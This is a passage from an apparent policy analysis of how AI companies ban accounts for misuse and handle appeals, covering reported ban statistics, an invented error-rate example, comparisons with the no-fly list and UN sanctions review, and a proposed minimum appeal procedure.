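| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
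|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled in the latest period. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, reviewed appeals more carefully, or started banning different kinds of account. The totals do not separate espionage from spam, so they do not show which of these happened. The periods may not be fully comparable, because since January 2026 Anthropic has also listed breaches of its terms of service and regional policy as grounds for action.

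OpenAI's main transparency page gives totals for government requests and child safety, but none for bans or appeals. Its separate EU tables cover complaints, but they include warnings in the count of service suspensions, so they are difficult to compare with Anthropic's figures.

Companies with the same reversal rate can have different error rates. In this invented example, two companies publish identical figures, but one is wrong 20 times as often as the other.

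| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongful bans | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 500 | 500 |
| Rightly banned users who appeal | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Reversals, all of them wrongful bans | 400 | 400 |
| Published reversal rate | 10% | 10% |
| True error rate | 1% | 20% |
| Wrongful bans left in place | 600 | 19,600 |

Half of Company A's wrongly banned users appeal, compared with one in 40 at Company B. Perhaps B's notices are vague, its appeal form is hard to find, or its users can easily switch to another model. Most appeals at both companies come from people who were rightly banned, since appealing takes a threat actor almost no effort. A company can therefore have a low reversal rate even if it has wrongly banned many people, and a high rate may mean only that innocent people find it easy to appeal.

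Some people lose access because of mistakes that have nothing to do with threat actors. In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, started by rvarella, OpenAI's support staff acknowledged a "known issue" that had wrongly deactivated some accounts, and asked people who were still locked out to open a support ticket. In *Pro 5x account deactivated on 2026/06/26*, a customer complained of a generic notice and no meaningful human review, though nobody has confirmed the complaint. When a company knows that a fault closed accounts, it can search for the affected accounts itself instead of waiting for appeals.

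### Reasons, detection and secret evidence

If an AI company tells a penetration tester only that she broke its rules on hacking, she cannot defend herself. If it also tells her the date and the target, she can send the contract that authorised the test. An intruder already knows what he attacked, so he learns fairly little from the same details. But if the company tells him that his payment card linked him to an earlier ban, he will use a different card next time.

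A company can usually tell a banned user what conduct led to the ban without revealing how it was detected. Even this reveals something, because an actor running ten schemes learns which one the company noticed. It also doesn't work when the ban rests only on a link to a threat actor. Someone banned for sharing a VPN exit point with a threat actor has no misconduct to explain and needs to know about the link. The company could let that person pass an identity check or have an independent reviewer examine the evidence.

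The US government faced this problem earlier with its no-fly list, which bars suspected terrorists from flights. It used to refuse to confirm whether someone was on the list. In 2014, a federal judge ruled that the appeal process was unconstitutional, and the government changed it the following year.

| System | What the person learns | Who else examines the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
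| US no-fly list | Citizens and permanent residents stopped from flying can learn that they are listed and may get an unclassified summary of reasons | A judge, if the person sues | The summary may omit most of the evidence, and a government official makes the final decision |
| UN Ombudsperson for the Islamic State and Al-Qaida sanctions list | The substance of the case, as far as states allow | The Ombudsperson, who is independent of the states that proposed the listing | States can withhold secret evidence, and people on other UN lists cannot apply |
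| British special advocates | In some cases, enough of the allegations to instruct a lawyer | A security-cleared lawyer who argues for the person, and a judge | After seeing the secret evidence, the lawyer generally cannot discuss the case with the person |

The most useful feature of the Ombudsperson process for AI companies is that, once she recommends removing a name, those who want to keep it on the list have to act. The name comes off after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep it or the matter goes to the Security Council. This is a much stronger safeguard than advice the committee can ignore.

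An AI company could give an outside reviewer similar power over disputed bans. This would be easier than in a sanctions case because the company owns most of the evidence and can show it to anyone it trusts. Tips from intelligence agencies are the exception. If neither the company nor the reviewer can examine the basis for a tip, the company should treat it only as a reason to investigate, and should base any ban on what the investigation finds.

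### Privacy and equal treatment

Providers scan everyone's conversations to find a few threat actors, and that includes conversations with people asking about an illness, a divorce or a crime committed against them. Some of these people will stop asking if they think a stranger may read the conversation. The intrusion is much smaller if software does the scanning, staff open only flagged conversations, and the provider logs who opened them and deletes the records on schedule.

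But keeping records longer can sometimes help the user. If a criminal steals a customer's key, the customer may need the request logs to prove it. A provider that monitored less would also have to rely more on crude evidence such as a person's location or employer. Limited monitoring is usually fairer than relying on such evidence, because the provider can judge people by what they do.

Laws on discrimination by nationality vary between countries. Anthropic's standing policy excludes customers by location and ownership, while the June order covered foreign nationals as such, as Fortune (2026) reported. British equality law treats nationality as part of race and generally forbids service providers to discriminate by it, so a company that followed an American order to exclude foreigners could breach British law. The EU's directive on racial equality covers ethnic origin but expressly leaves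 out nationality. In the United States, some courts have read an 1866 civil rights law as forbidding private companies to refuse contracts because someone is not a citizen, though a company following a federal order would have a strong defence.

Exclusion by nationality is also harder to appeal. Someone accused of writing malware can produce evidence that they did not, but a Norwegian excluded for her nationality has no accusation to disprove. She can only ask for an exception, so a fair nationality rule needs a licence or verified-access route that she can realistically use.

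### A minimum procedure

A company can reply that it is a business, not a court, and may choose its customers. This argument is persuasive when the customer can easily go elsewhere. It is weaker when only a few companies offer comparable models, when they copy one another's bans, or when a government asked for the exclusion. The company can add that a hearing before every ban would give attackers time to finish. That is a good reason to act before a hearing, but it does not justify refusing a review afterwards. A company can cut access at once and still do the following.

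1. Give a graded notice. It names the rule, the conduct, the dates, whether software made the decision and how to appeal. It also names any government that ordered the exclusion, if the law allows, so that the user knows whom to challenge. In serious cases the company can withhold details or briefly delay the notice while it looks for linked accounts. Writing the notice is cheap, and the main cost is what threat actors learn from it.

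2. Have a person review every appeal. At ten minutes each, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or 64 full-time staff for six months. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans in advance would take more than 1,800, so advance review makes sense mainly for whole organisations and established business customers.

3. Set a deadline, such as two working days for a suspended business and two weeks for everyone else. If the company misses it, the user gets the account back with the riskiest requests blocked. The company has to pay for spare staff, and some threat actors will get back in for a while.

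4. Use a reviewer who did not make the original decision. A second person needs time to learn the case, which could mean days for a difficult attribution. A small provider may have to pay an outsider.

5. Correct shared lists. When a ban turns out to be wrong, the company tells everyone it warned, even though this means admitting mistakes to its competitors.

6. Publish bans, appeals, reversals and waiting times by type of violation, along with an error rate from a random sample of bans. Rechecking 1,000 bans would take about 167 hours at ten minutes each. It would find around 10 mistakes at Company A and 200 at Company B, provided the reviewers were accurate and did not know who had appealed.

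Threat actors will abuse any appeal process that is free. An operator with 25,000 banned accounts could file 25,000 appeals and take up more than 4,000 hours of reviewers' time. The company can treat linked accounts as a single appeal and give a separate review to anyone who says they don't belong to the group and proves their identity. That would protect most innocent customers caught in a ban on a shared pool of accounts, but not those afraid to give their names.
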